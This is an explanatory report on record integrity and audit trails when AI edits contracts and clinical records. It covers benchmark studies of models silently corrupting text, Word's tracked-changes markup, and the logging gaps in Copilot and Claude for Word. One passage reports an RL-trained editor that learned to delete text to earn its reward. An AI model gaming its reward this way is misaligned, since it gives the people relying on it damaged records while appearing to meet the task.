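# Document integrity and audit trails when AI edits legal, medical and official records

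## What makes a record trustworthy, and where AI enters

A record is a document kept as evidence of what people agreed, observed, said or decided. Signed leases, nurses' notes, police reports, hearing transcripts and planning committee minutes are all records. They differ from other documents in how people later use them, as when a court, an auditor or the next doctor on shift relies on the text to learn about something they did not witness. The international standard for the field, ISO's *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), defines records by their role as evidence, and describes evidence as proof of a transaction that is "inviolate and complete".

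AI software now edits contracts, drafts clinical notes and police reports, transcribes speech and helps lawyers write court filings. Any of these uses can alter the content of a record. Whether anyone can detect the alteration afterwards depends partly on how the software changes text and partly on safeguards that predate the software.

### Integrity, authenticity and accuracy

People who call a record trustworthy may mean several things, and AI can damage one of them while leaving the rest alone.

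A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, except for authorised changes that are also recorded. Suppose a supplier and a customer sign a contract with payment due in 30 days, and a year later the customer's copy shows 60. If nobody approved the change and nothing in the file documents it, the record has lost its integrity, even if both parties would have been happy with 60 days. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records*, a guide to records management, recommends that organisations decide who may add to a finished record and label every later addition as an addition.

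A record is authentic if it is what it is presented as being, and was made by the person and at the time shown on it. Suppose a junior doctor examines a patient and writes the note, but a consultant who never entered the room signs it as the author. The note is not authentic, even if every sentence in it is true and nobody has altered it since.

Archivists often use "authenticity" more broadly, to include integrity. *Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* divides authenticity into two questions: whether the stated person wrote the record, and whether anyone has since altered it in a way that changed its essential character. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records Management* (2009), which binds US federal agencies, puts protection against unauthorised alteration under authenticity and audit trails under integrity. It helps to keep the two terms separate when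 discussing AI, because an AI edit can change a clause in a contract whose signatures are genuine.

A record is accurate if what it says is true, which is separate from whether it has integrity or is authentic. Suppose a police officer writes that a driver ran a red light when the light was green. If the report comes out of an archive twenty years later, unaltered and with the officer's real signature, it has integrity and is authentic, but it is still false.

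Archivists cannot go back and observe the event a record describes, so they judge the record partly by the process that produced it. The glossary in *Team Canada*, from the InterPARES research project on preserving electronic records, ties reliability to the completeness of a record's form and the amount of control over its creation. The more standardised and rigorous the procedure, the more reliable archivists presume the record to be. Adding an AI tool to an established procedure puts that presumption in question, because the procedure gained its reputation without the tool.

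### Drafts, versions and the data around them

Most records go through drafts before they are final. A draft is a text made to be corrected. A version is the text as it stood at one save, and the final record is the version that the responsible person signs, files or issues. Drafts can also matter as evidence. InterPARES counts a draft as a kind of record, and under the federal rules a draft that staff circulate by email may be a record.

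The federal rules require recordkeeping systems to prevent unauthorised changes to "declared" records, which are roughly the ones that somebody has formally entered into the system. Much AI editing happens earlier, while the text is still a draft. If a wrong figure gets into the draft and nobody corrects it before the record is declared, the system protects that figure along with the rest of the record.

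Metadata is data about a document, such as its author, dates, versions and edit history. Some of it is saved in the file and travels with it, and some exists only in the system that stores the file. When a user copies a clause from a contract into an AI chat window, the metadata is not copied with it. The clause the AI returns has no history unless the word processor starts one when the user pastes it in.

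An audit trail is a time-ordered account of who or what created, viewed, changed or deleted a record. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets demanding requirements for these trails. They must be secure, computer-generated and time-stamped, they must record "operator entries and actions", and changes must not obscure earlier information. Such a trail can show that a doctor's account saved a new version at 14:07, but not that a chatbot wrote three of the new sentences, unless someone built the system to capture that.

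A hash value is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. It changes if any part of the file changes, even a single digit in a 90-page contract. If someone computes the value on the day of signing and keeps it safe, anyone can compute it again later to check whether the file has changed. The check doesn't show what changed, who changed it, or whether the contract was correct to begin with. Engineers can also chain and sign hash values to protect a whole history of edits.

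### How a language model edits

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and writing assistants, produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one.

The simplest way to edit with a language model is whole-text regeneration. The user provides a passage and an instruction, such as to make clause 4 less stiff, and the model writes out the whole passage again, including the words nobody wanted to change. The model has the old text in its input and will usually reproduce those words, but it does so by prediction, and nothing in ordinary generation forces the copy to be exact.

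Most of the output is copied text. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) examined 482 edits to short documents and program code and found that 74% to 98% of the tokens in the correct result, depending on the collection, were in whole lines already present in the input. A model that regenerates this text could accidentally change any of those tokens.

Other things equal, the more text a model rewrites, the more likely it is to change something. Suppose, for illustration, that a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999 and that errors are independent. It would then reproduce a 5,000-token contract without error with probability 0.9999^5000, or about 61%, and a 50-token clause with probability 99.5%. Real errors are not independent, and measured rates vary with the task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that leading models had damaged a quarter of document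 content after 20 interactions.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a short scientific article describes a system with 12 layers and, two lines later, cites a source that does not exist. A rewrite of the whole block fixes the citation but also changes the 12 layers to 16, and the file still converts to a clean PDF. Yang scripted this error to test a safeguard, so the example doesn't show how often models do this, but it does show how little there is for a reader to notice. The switch to 16 is an unrequested change, meaning one that the AI made and the user did not ask for. It is also an unmarked change, because the next reader cannot tell from the document that it was made.

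In targeted replacement, the model quotes the text to be replaced and supplies the new wording, and ordinary software makes the swap. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for a file-editing function of its Claude models, requires the old text to match the file exactly, including spaces. It tells developers to return an error if the old text matches nowhere or in several places. The rest of the file stays the same because the model never rewrites it. The request contains both the old and new wording, so it is also a small piece of evidence if anyone keeps it. Anthropic advises developers to back up files before an edit, which has mattered more since the company removed the tool's undo command in April 2025.

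This method can also fail. If "thirty (30) days" appears in both the payment clause and the termination clause, a tool that doesn't check for multiple matches may change the wrong one. In Liu's tests, search-and-replace instructions reproduced the correct text exactly in only 81% to 94% of cases, because some search text was ambiguous. The model can also select too much text to replace. When Yang had a live model propose replacements for short runs of lines, about 6% of the replacements that passed the automatic checks still failed to preserve an unrelated sentence about layers.

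Regeneration also has advantages. *SWE-Edit* (2026), a study of AI programming tools, describes find-and-replace as efficient for local changes but brittle. It describes regeneration as more robust for complex restructuring but inefficient and error-prone on long files. *Reviser* (2026) compared small models trained on the same data to edit in one of these two ways. The models that regenerated text were better at correcting grammar, but they changed text they should have kept when the task was to make wording neutral.

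Users may not know whether an AI editor is changing one passage or rewriting the whole document. In *Introducing canvas* (2024), which announced an editing window for ChatGPT, OpenAI described training its model to make targeted edits when the user had selected a passage and otherwise to favour rewrites. The same request could therefore expose one sentence or the whole document to change, depending on whether the user had selected text first. Very few users would have guessed that the selection mattered so much. OpenAI described this behaviour as still evolving, and it may well work differently now.

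### Where AI touches a record

AI is used at four points in a record's life: capture, drafting, editing, and summarising for a later reader. These points differ in how much of the earlier state normally survives.

At capture, speech-recognition software turns speech into text, and the recording is the only full evidence of what was said. A clinic or police force that keeps the audio can replay any disputed part. If it deletes the audio, it can check the transcript only against the memories of the people who were in the room.

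In drafting, a model composes a document from other material. An ambient scribe, for example, is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which a clinician then corrects and signs. The signed note is kept as the record, but the AI draft, meaning the text before a person edited it, survives only if the system saves it separately. The same is true of the instructions and source material behind the draft. Without the AI draft, nobody can tell which sentences the signer wrote and which the AI wrote and the signer left unchanged.

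Editing starts from an existing text and usually leaves the most evidence of what changed, such as an older file, a version history, or a copy in the other side's inbox. Anyone who has both versions can compare them. The worst case is an assistant that overwrites the only copy. More often, probably, the evidence exists but nobody checks it, because a polished paragraph raises no suspicion.

Summarising a record does not change it. But an insurance claims handler who reads a one-page summary of a 300-page medical file bases their decision on the summary, which may disappear when they close the window. If so, two years later the full file will still exist, but there will be no trace of what the handler read. If they paste the summary into a letter instead, it becomes part of a new record, along with any errors it contains.

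### The editor that older safeguards assumed

Rules for records were developed with human authors in mind. InterPARES defines an act as "the conscious exercise of will by a person". The Food and Drug Administration's audit trails log what an "operator" does. Ohio State University Libraries say a record should come from someone with direct knowledge of the facts and be made at the time of the events or soon afterwards. US courts apply a similar rule to business records. According to a teaching outline from Indiana University, the employee who made an entry must have known of the event personally or heard of it from another employee who did. Courts presume this knowledge if the information appears to come from someone who worked for the business, as it would in an AI-written entry under an employee's name.

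All this assumes an editor who changes only what they mean to change. A person who opens a contract to fix the payment term leaves the rest alone, because that takes no effort. If a dispute follows, a lawyer can question that person under oath about what they changed and why.

Typists who retyped a page to correct one word also made new mistakes elsewhere on it, so offices proofread the new page against the original. A model that regenerates a whole text to make an edit creates a similar risk, but its errors are harder to notice. A typist's slip tends to be visible, such as a doubled letter or a missing line, while a model substitutes a sensible word in a well-formed sentence. A typist can also testify about the change. If someone asks a model next year why it wrote 60, it will generate new text that may read like a recollection but isn't one.

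The older framework allows for machines. Ohio State's guide accepts records from instruments that a business routinely uses, and ISO allows software to count as an "agent" if it routinely performs records processes. A blood-pressure monitor's reading can go straight into the chart because the monitor gives much the same reading under the same conditions, so someone can test it once and rely on it afterwards. Language models are harder to rely on in this way because, as companies usually run them, their output varies from one attempt to the next. Yang had to present each live-model result as a single random draw because the service ignored the setting that controls randomness.

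That means much depends on the person who signs. InterPARES describes a signature on an electronic record as a mark by which the signatory takes responsibility for the content or consents to it. A signature never showed that the signatory had checked each line against an earlier text, but there was little need for it to do so when the signatory or a nearby colleague had typed the changes.

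## How AI editing changes text nobody asked it to change

How carefully a signer must check an AI-edited document depends on how often the software changes text outside the request and how visible those changes are. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, published in April 2026 by Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research, provides some of the most detailed figures on both, using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called DELEGATE-52.

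### Making an edit and reversing it

Accidental damage is hard to measure because it requires comparing the model's edit with a correct one, and writing correct versions for thousands of edits takes a lot of expert time. The researchers avoided this work by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse.

One of their test documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the backward instruction is to merge those files into one ledger in date order. Doing both perfectly would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers call this pair of edits a round trip. The model makes each edit in a fresh session, with the current files and the new instruction but no memory of earlier work.

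They then ran ten round trips, each starting from the previous one's output, for a total of 20 edits. Errors carry forward, as they would in a file that colleagues keep handing to an AI assistant. Most documents came with fewer than ten different tasks, so the later round trips repeated some of them.

After each round trip, software compared the result with the original and calculated a score:

RS@k = sim(original, reconstruction after k/2 round trips)

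Here k is the number of edits so far, and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1, which the researchers report as a percentage. RS@20 is the score at the end of the chain.

The researchers compared content rather than wording because general-purpose similarity scores often miss small changes that matter. For each of 52 kinds of document, they wrote a program that breaks the text into its parts and compares those. A recipe's score, for example, depends 40% on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, while writing it as 0.2 kg makes no difference. A score of 75 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words have changed, since one wrong number can lower the score more than a clumsy paragraph.

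A model that ignored both instructions would return the original document and score 100%. To see whether this was happening, the researchers had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 individual edits. The model had attempted the task in 93.8% of them, although in 16.7% it had attempted only part of it. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' performance. The method also can't show which of the two edits in a round trip caused the damage.

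### Losses over twenty edits

The researchers tested 19 models, and all of them lost content as the edits went on. These are the scores for the three strongest models and two older ones:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
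| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models averaged about 75% at the end, the paper's headline loss of 25%. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. The researchers considered a model ready to work unsupervised on a given kind of document if it scored at least 98%. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models reached that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it for only 11 of the 52 kinds of document.

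Few contracts go through 20 complete transformations, so the first column is probably closer to ordinary office use. After a single round trip, the three strongest models lost 3% to 6%. That is much less than 25%, but still a lot for a document in which every clause may matter.

The losses slowed over time. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip and about 2% in each of the last five, finishing at 71.5% after ten. If it had kept losing content at the first round trip's rate, it would have finished at about 56% (0.943^10). The losses continued when the researchers extended the chain to 100 edits, with GPT 5.4 falling to 58.7%.

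The test's design may explain part of this slowdown. In a side experiment on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 finished at about 87% when it repeated one task ten times, and at about 67% when it worked through a mix of tasks. Different kinds of edit introduced different errors, whereas the results of repeating one task fell into a fairly stable cycle. The researchers suspect that ten different tasks per document would have produced larger losses in the main test too. Averaging probably also plays a role, because documents that have already lost most of their content can add little to any further drop in the average.

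### A few large failures

In individual runs, a model would often reproduce a document almost perfectly for several round trips and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. The researchers call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of all the damage. The stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

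Someone who checks only an assistant's first few edits can miss critical failures that occur later. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of its runs, and by the tenth round trip 55.2% of its runs had had at least one. Among the runs with no critical failure in the first round trip, about 48% had one later ((55.2 − 13.9) / 86.1). Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38.1% of its runs.

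The researchers also separated deletion, where content goes missing, from corruption, where content is still there but wrong, by counting the items in a document before and after editing. If a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 70%, the five missing entries count as 5 points of deletion and the remaining 25 points count as corruption. The method is a little crude, because it misses a deletion when the model also invents an entry.

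Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the strong models Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, the gap between weak and strong models was smaller, with deletion's share ranging from 28% to 43%. In both analyses, strong models mainly corrupted text rather than deleting it.

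That makes their errors harder to catch. If an assistant drops three pages of a lease, someone may well notice the changed page count, but if it only alters the notice period in clause 19, the lease still looks normal. A stronger model may therefore damage fewer documents, but a larger share of the damage may go unnoticed.

### What made the damage worse

Editing damaged longer documents more. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and by about 3.6 points after ten. Many commercial contracts are longer than any document in this test.

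Irrelevant files also made results worse. In the main test, each document came with related files that the model didn't need, such as an expense policy alongside a ledger. Without them, GPT 5.4 finished at 77.8% instead of 71.5%. The difference was only 0.4 points after the first round trip, so a short trial would have missed most of the effect. A lawyer who gives an assistant a whole deal folder to fix one agreement takes a similar risk.

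The type of document and the type of edit also seem to matter, although the effects were modest and measured on only one model, GPT 5.2. It did worse on natural prose than on repetitive, structured text, and worse at splitting, merging or classifying material than at making local changes to wording.

Giving the models tools didn't help, even though tools make targeted replacement possible. When four GPT models could read, write and delete files and run Python code, all four scored lower after 20 edits than they had without tools, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

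This result is only limited evidence about targeted replacement, because the models had no dedicated find-and-replace tool of the kind Anthropic provides for Claude. They could have written code to do the same job, but they often wrote out whole files instead, as GPT 5.4 did about half the time. Many tasks also involved reorganising an entire document, so replacing a single passage would not have been enough. A good targeted editing tool could do much better on a request to change one clause.

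### Contracts and clinical notes are missing from the test

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* covers 52 kinds of document, including chess games, weaving patterns and crystal structures. None is a contract, clinical note, police report or court filing. The closest are probably emails, accounting ledgers, earnings statements and subtitles. The researchers needed documents in a standard plain-text format that a program could break into parts, and few legal or medical records are in such a format.

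The study also had to leave out edits with many acceptable results, such as improving the style of a passage, because no instruction can specify a single way to undo them. This gap matters because making a letter or a clause read better is an obvious request to make of an AI editor.

It is hard to say whether contracts would do better or worse than the documents in the test, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of how much of a contract an AI editor will damage. Contracts are mostly prose, which counts against them, but changing a payment date is a much smaller task than splitting a ledger into a dozen files and putting it back together.

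Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, makes this point more broadly. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking. The test did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or whether users were satisfied, and the researchers don't want it read as a measure of overall ability or a case against using AI at work. They also note that their tool setup was simple, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking loops, specialised tools and human oversight.

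These are fair points, and the tool setup was basic. But the follow-up gives no figures for how much the commercial safeguards help, and Microsoft sells AI editing products. The follow-up also does not withdraw the original results. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, which matches the range across the five best models in the paper.

The age of the results is a bigger reason for caution. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, and newer models have since superseded all the leading ones. Scores were rising quickly, from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 sixteen months later. Late-2026 models would probably score higher still, though GPT 5.4 was 26.5 points short of 98.

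### Editing too much and editing too little

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, provide more recent evidence from OfficeEditBench, a test of AI products on ordinary office files. They gave 170 editing tasks to ByteDance's Doubao, OpenAI's Codex and an AI office assistant called WorkBuddy, and froze the results on 26 September 2026. The Codex files carry the model label gpt-6-sol, so at least one product was running a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52.

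Wu and Wu distinguish two editing errors, under-editing and over-editing. In one of their tasks, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved figure is 20,075,477. The assistant has to correct the workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the conclusions that rely on the number, while leaving the raw source records, the other states and the other months unchanged. It under-edits if it corrects the workbook but not the slides, and over-edits if it rewrites the source records.

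Over-editing introduces changes nobody requested, while under-editing leaves a record that contradicts itself even though every change was authorized. A strict instruction to change nothing else may help prevent unrequested changes but make the contradictions worse.

| Product | Easy tasks passed | Medium tasks passed | Hard tasks with all files delivered | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
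| WorkBuddy | 43 of 50 | 37 of 70 | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Doubao | 29 of 50 | 35 of 70 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Codex | 42 of 50 | 44 of 70 | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Each hard task involves a spreadsheet of at least 160,000 rows, a deck of more than 100 slides and a document of roughly 90 to 100 pages, along with two or three files of evidence about which changes were approved. The products nearly always returned a complete set of files that opened normally, but no set met all the requirements. A reviewer who checked only that the files arrived and opened would have accepted almost all of the work.

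Missed updates and unrequested changes both contributed to the zeros. No product made all the required updates on any hard task. WorkBuddy failed checks on text that should have stayed the same in 34 of its 46 complete deliveries, Doubao in 45 of 50 and Codex in all 49. These counts don't distinguish trivial alterations from serious ones.

For anyone who handles contracts, the most worrying example is a medium task in which WorkBuddy had to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It changed the deadline correctly in both the text and a table. But in both places it also removed the original term's requirement for a compliant invoice, which nothing in the request justified.

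Someone checking this edit would look for "30 days", find it and move on. The old wording is gone, so nothing on the page would prompt them to ask about invoices. In a real payment clause, the customer might have lost the right to hold back payment until a proper invoice arrived. The two places also agree, so an internal consistency check would not have caught the problem.

In another medium task, WorkBuddy changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but failed to update the text and a table that listed a flight exactly 15 minutes late as on time. In a third, according to the person who ran the test, it replaced a spreadsheet formula for an average with the current result. The number was right that day, but it would no longer update when the data changed.

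Some unrequested changes were outside the visible text. On the easy tasks, Codex made every requested change but failed eight tasks because a hidden worksheet had become visible. This is harmless in many workbooks, but it would matter a great deal if the hidden sheet held a company's profit margins and the file was going to a customer.

The scores need some caution. An output passes only if it satisfies every automatic check, so an almost perfect file and a useless one both count as failures. On the hard tasks, the average partial scores were between about 44 and 51 out of 100. No human experts independently reviewed the verdicts, and some look wrong. In one task, Codex entered the exact approved figure in a chart but failed because the reference answer had been rounded and was 23 megawatt-hours too high. In another, it clearly excluded four cancelled flights but failed because it didn't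 use the Chinese phrase the checker required.

Wu and Wu also warn against ranking the products, because the testers allowed some retries and did not hold conditions equal. The 50 hard tasks reuse just four business scenarios, so they are less varied than 50 separate scenarios would be. The zeros mean that no output met every automatic requirement, but we don't know how many outputs a careful manager would have accepted. The dropped invoice condition doesn't depend on a disputed verdict, because the checker stored the actual text.

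### Attempts to fix the problem

Under-editing also occurs outside spreadsheets and slides. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models that change a fact in a scientific manuscript also update the statements that depend on it. If a study's sample shrinks from 4,000 people to 40, a later sentence that calls it "large" has to change too, even though it contains no number to search for. On the hardest cases of this kind, the strongest system missed roughly 30% of the dependent statements. Contracts have similar dependencies, since changing a defined term alters the meaning of every clause that uses it.

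One response is to track these dependencies explicitly. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an editing system that retrieves the parts of a document connected to the passage being changed. In 200 of its test cases, the system must find every section that refers to the edited content. A missed connection would leave the same contradiction as before.

Another response is to train models to preserve what they were not asked to change. The DELEGATE-52 paper suggests using its tasks for this, but warns that a model could learn to earn the reward by not editing at all. The reward therefore has to depend on both following the instruction and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

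*RLDE* (November 2026) describes an editor trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. When the reward had no penalty for losing meaning, the model learned to delete text, and its edited texts shrank to 55% of their original length. With the full reward they kept 97% of their length, and the score for retained meaning rose from 0.62 to 0.93, though the gain in readability fell from 14.2 points to 10.1. A retention score of 0.93 might be good enough for a newsletter, but the part missing from a lease could include the invoice condition.

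## Tracked changes in contracts: how they work and what they miss

Tracked changes are lawyers' standard way to catch an edit like the dropped invoice condition. When Track Changes is on in Microsoft Word, deleted text stays in the document with a line through it and new text appears in colour, each labelled with the editor's name and the date. The two sides in a negotiation send these marked-up drafts, called redlines, back and forth until they agree on every change. But a redline shows only the changes made with tracking on, and both people and AI tools can edit with it off.

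### Inside the file

A Word file is a compressed package of files in XML, a format that marks each piece of content with labels called tags. Word puts tracked insertions inside a w:ins tag and tracked deletions inside a w:del tag.

Suppose a supply contract requires the customer to pay within 30 days of receiving a compliant invoice. The supplier's lawyer, Dana Reyes, switches tracking on and has an AI assistant shorten the period to 14 days. Much simplified, the clause in the file now looks like this:

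```xml
The Customer shall pay within
<w:del w:author="Dana Reyes" w:date="2026-11-12T14:07:00Z">30</w:del>
<w:ins w:author="Dana Reyes" w:date="2026-11-12T14:07:00Z">14</w:ins>
days of receiving a compliant invoice.
```

The markup contains the old wording, the new wording, a name and a time. It has no field for the instruction Reyes gave or for whether software chose the words.

Now suppose Reyes had first asked the assistant to tidy the clause, and switched tracking on only afterwards. If the tidying removed the invoice condition, the file would look like this:

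```xml
The Customer shall pay within
<w:del w:author="Dana Reyes" w:date="2026-11-12T14:07:00Z">30</w:del>
<w:ins w:author="Dana Reyes" w:date="2026-11-12T14:07:00Z">14</w:ins>
days of delivery.
```

The customer's lawyer sees one marked change and negotiates it back to 30 days. The words "of delivery" look like part of the original text. This redline may be more dangerous than a draft with no marks, because the visible change suggests that the supplier has disclosed every change.

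### Accepting changes and removing names

If the customer accepts the change to 14 days, Word deletes the old number and removes the tags around the new one. If the customer rejects it, Word deletes the new number and restores the old one. In both cases, the name and date disappear with the tags, and the clause looks as if it had never been edited. Finding out later who proposed 14 days requires an earlier copy of the file or the version history in the system that stores it.

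Switching tracking off leaves the existing marks in place, but later edits are unmarked. Word can lock tracking with a password so that colleagues don't switch it off by accident, although Microsoft warns that the lock is not a security feature.

Users can also hide the marks. Word's No Markup view shows the text as it would read with every change accepted, but the old wording and the editors' names are still in the file. A lawyer who mistakes this view for a clean copy may send the other side a history of the client's negotiating positions.

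Partly to avoid such accidents, law firms often strip personal information from a file before it leaves the office. Legal Office Guru's *Why does Track Changes show "Author" for all changes?* explains that Word's Document Inspector, which does the stripping, also turns on a setting that removes names whenever someone saves the file. Every tracked change then shows "Author" instead of a name, including changes the other side makes later. Turning the setting off brings names back for new changes, but nobody can recover the old names from that file. Newer versions of Word display a warning when a user opens a document with this setting on.

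### The name on a change

Even when a change carries a name, the name is weak evidence of who made it. Word takes the name from a box in its options, as Legal Office Guru explains. That name may be wrong because a new employee inherited someone's computer, or because someone deliberately typed in a colleague's name. Anyone who can edit the file's XML can also change the name and the date.

Word has put the wrong names on changes even when users did nothing to cause it. In February 2023 an anonymous novelist asked on Microsoft's support forum why strangers' names had appeared on edits to an unshared manuscript (*Random people showing up in Track Changes??*, 2023). Another user in the thread described a document in which Word credited the same formatting to three different strangers within an hour.

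Microsoft blamed a coding error that affected documents between 31 January and 9 February 2023, according to an explanation that a customer later posted in the same discussion. In some situations, such as when several people were editing at once, Word could put an outsider's name on new edits and on tracked changes already in the file. Microsoft said the outsiders never had access to the documents. The company stopped the fault from recurring but warned that affected documents might still show the wrong author, and it advised users to return to an earlier version.

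The fault lasted ten days, and Microsoft's notice refers mainly to formatting edits. But a contract from that period could still name an editor who never saw it, and nothing in the markup would give a reader reason to doubt the name. Anyone who needs to prove authorship in a dispute should look for evidence outside the markup, such as the email used to send the draft or the storage system's record of who opened it.

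### Does Copilot track its edits?

Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude can both edit a contract inside Word. Neither company promises that every edit will appear as a tracked change.

According to Cloudscout's *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (2026), a copy of a Microsoft product announcement from February, Copilot's chat can edit the open document directly by default, although users can switch this off. Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of whether Copilot can turn on change tracking.

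Microsoft's support page *Edit with Copilot in Word* states that Copilot tracks its edits if tracking is already on, but cannot switch tracking on or off. The page still listed this limitation in September 2026. Yet in April, Hendrich (2026) had announced in *Copilot in Word* that users could turn tracking on from Copilot, starting with preview users on Windows. On 8 June, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that this ability would reach eligible users on Windows and Mac by early July.

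The support page is probably out of date, since it also says Copilot cannot add comments, and the June notice lists that ability among the new features. As of late 2026, Copilot users on Windows or Mac can most likely get Track Changes by asking for it.

It is less clear whether Copilot tracks its edits when the user doesn't ask it to. Microsoft describes changes as "visible by default", which could mean that Copilot tracks all its edits or only that Word displays whatever it has tracked. The company's sample prompt begins by telling Copilot to turn on Track Changes, which suggests that Copilot doesn't do this automatically. The safe assumption is that Copilot's edits are untracked unless tracking was on before the request.

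Copilot has other protections, but they mainly help the person using it. That person can undo an edit or open an earlier version. When Copilot uses the person's work files and emails to edit a shared document, it shows a preview and waits for approval. A customer who receives the finished file by email has none of these protections. Microsoft also warns that Copilot may delete a comment when it edits the paragraph the comment is attached to. If a colleague had written "client insists on the compliant invoice" beside the payment clause, Copilot could delete that reminder along with the condition.

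### How Claude for Word handles changes

Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, the July 2026 documentation for its Word add-in, describes tracked changes as a mode that the user enters, where Claude's edits appear as ordinary Word insertions and deletions that the user can accept or reject. The Microsoft Marketplace listing uses similarly careful wording, describing edits that "can land" as tracked changes.

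When a user selects a passage, Claude is meant to edit only that passage. This should limit unrequested changes elsewhere, but it would not protect the invoice condition if the user had selected the whole payment clause. Anthropic recommends human review before anyone sends a document to the other side in a deal.

Neither Anthropic's documentation nor Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot's tracked edits specify whose name appears on these edits. A firm can find out for its own setup by making a test edit and checking the label.

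If a tracked change carries only Reyes's name, the next reader can't tell that software wrote it, and if it carries only Claude's, the reader can't tell who asked for it. Word's markup has one author field for each change, so a tool can include both names only by putting them in the same label.

Microsoft already does better in Copilot Pages, a separate product for writing shared documents. Pages labels Copilot-generated text with Copilot's name and icon, plus the name of the person who prompted it. Selecting the profile picture also shows the date and time of the edit. This is close to what a contract negotiation needs, but the two sides usually exchange Word files, and text copied from Pages as plain text would lose these labels.

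### Is there a record of the prompt?

The prompt can matter as much as the name on a tracked change. The missing invoice condition was probably an accident if Reyes asked only for a shorter payment period, but not if Reyes asked the AI to remove the customer's protections without drawing attention to it. Word's revision markup doesn't contain the prompt, so any evidence of it has to come from the AI service or the company using it.

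For business accounts, Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden part of the user's mailbox, where the employer's retention rules can apply to them. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that it normally deletes Claude for Word inputs and outputs from its servers within 30 days. The user's browser stores the chat history, which does not sync to other devices and which the user can clear at any time. The organisation's custom retention periods do not apply to the add-in.

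In the same documentation, Anthropic stated that Claude for Word activity was missing from Enterprise audit logs, the built-in logs for its large customers, and from the Compliance API, which those customers use to retrieve records. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* help page from the April beta had made the broader statement that auditability was unavailable.

That blanket description no longer holds, because companies can now build their own log. Anthropic's *Security, admin auditability, and analytics* described in July how administrators could send the add-in's activity to a collector, a server that receives and stores it. As of 4 December 2026, the company's more detailed instructions offer this to Enterprise customers and to organisations that reach Claude through a cloud provider or their own gateway. Anthropic doesn't say there whether the July exclusion from the built-in logs has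 ended, so customers shouldn't assume it has.

If a company sets up a collector, the add-in can send it the prompt, the document's address, and the inputs and outputs of the tools Claude used to make edits for each request. With an Enterprise sign-in, the record also includes the user's email address. An investigator could use these records to connect Reyes's request to a particular edit, which they could not do with the Word file alone.

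In the usual setups, the record leaves out Claude's written replies, contrary to Anthropic's July description. It also leaves out the multiple-choice questions Claude asks and the user's answers. By default, the add-in cuts each prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters, so a long rewritten clause may be incomplete in the record. Administrators can raise the limit to 32,000.

The approval field in these logs records whether an edit needed the user's approval when the tool started, not whether the user saw or agreed to the edit. Claude also makes some changes by running scripts, which the add-in normally labels "deferred" whether or not they change the document. An auditor who searches only for automatically accepted edits would miss scripts run in the ordinary editing modes.

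The log can also fail without the user noticing. The add-in sends it from the user's browser, and if an administrator enters a collector address that the add-in rejects, it sends no activity traces or logs, and the task pane shows no warning. A company that wants this evidence should make a test edit and check that the log arrives, or it may discover the problem only when it needs the log for a dispute. Protecting the stored log from later alteration requires separate controls.

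### When the AI cannot see the changes

An AI can also misread tracked changes. When someone uploads a contract to a chatbot, other software often extracts the text before the model receives it, and the extracted text may differ from what the person sees in Word.

*What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) explains how this happens with tracked changes. Word puts ordinary text directly inside the paragraph but nests tracked insertions and deletions one level deeper, in their own containers. Software that reads only the top level skips both. In the example above, the model would receive "The Customer shall pay within days of receiving a compliant invoice", with the number of days missing.

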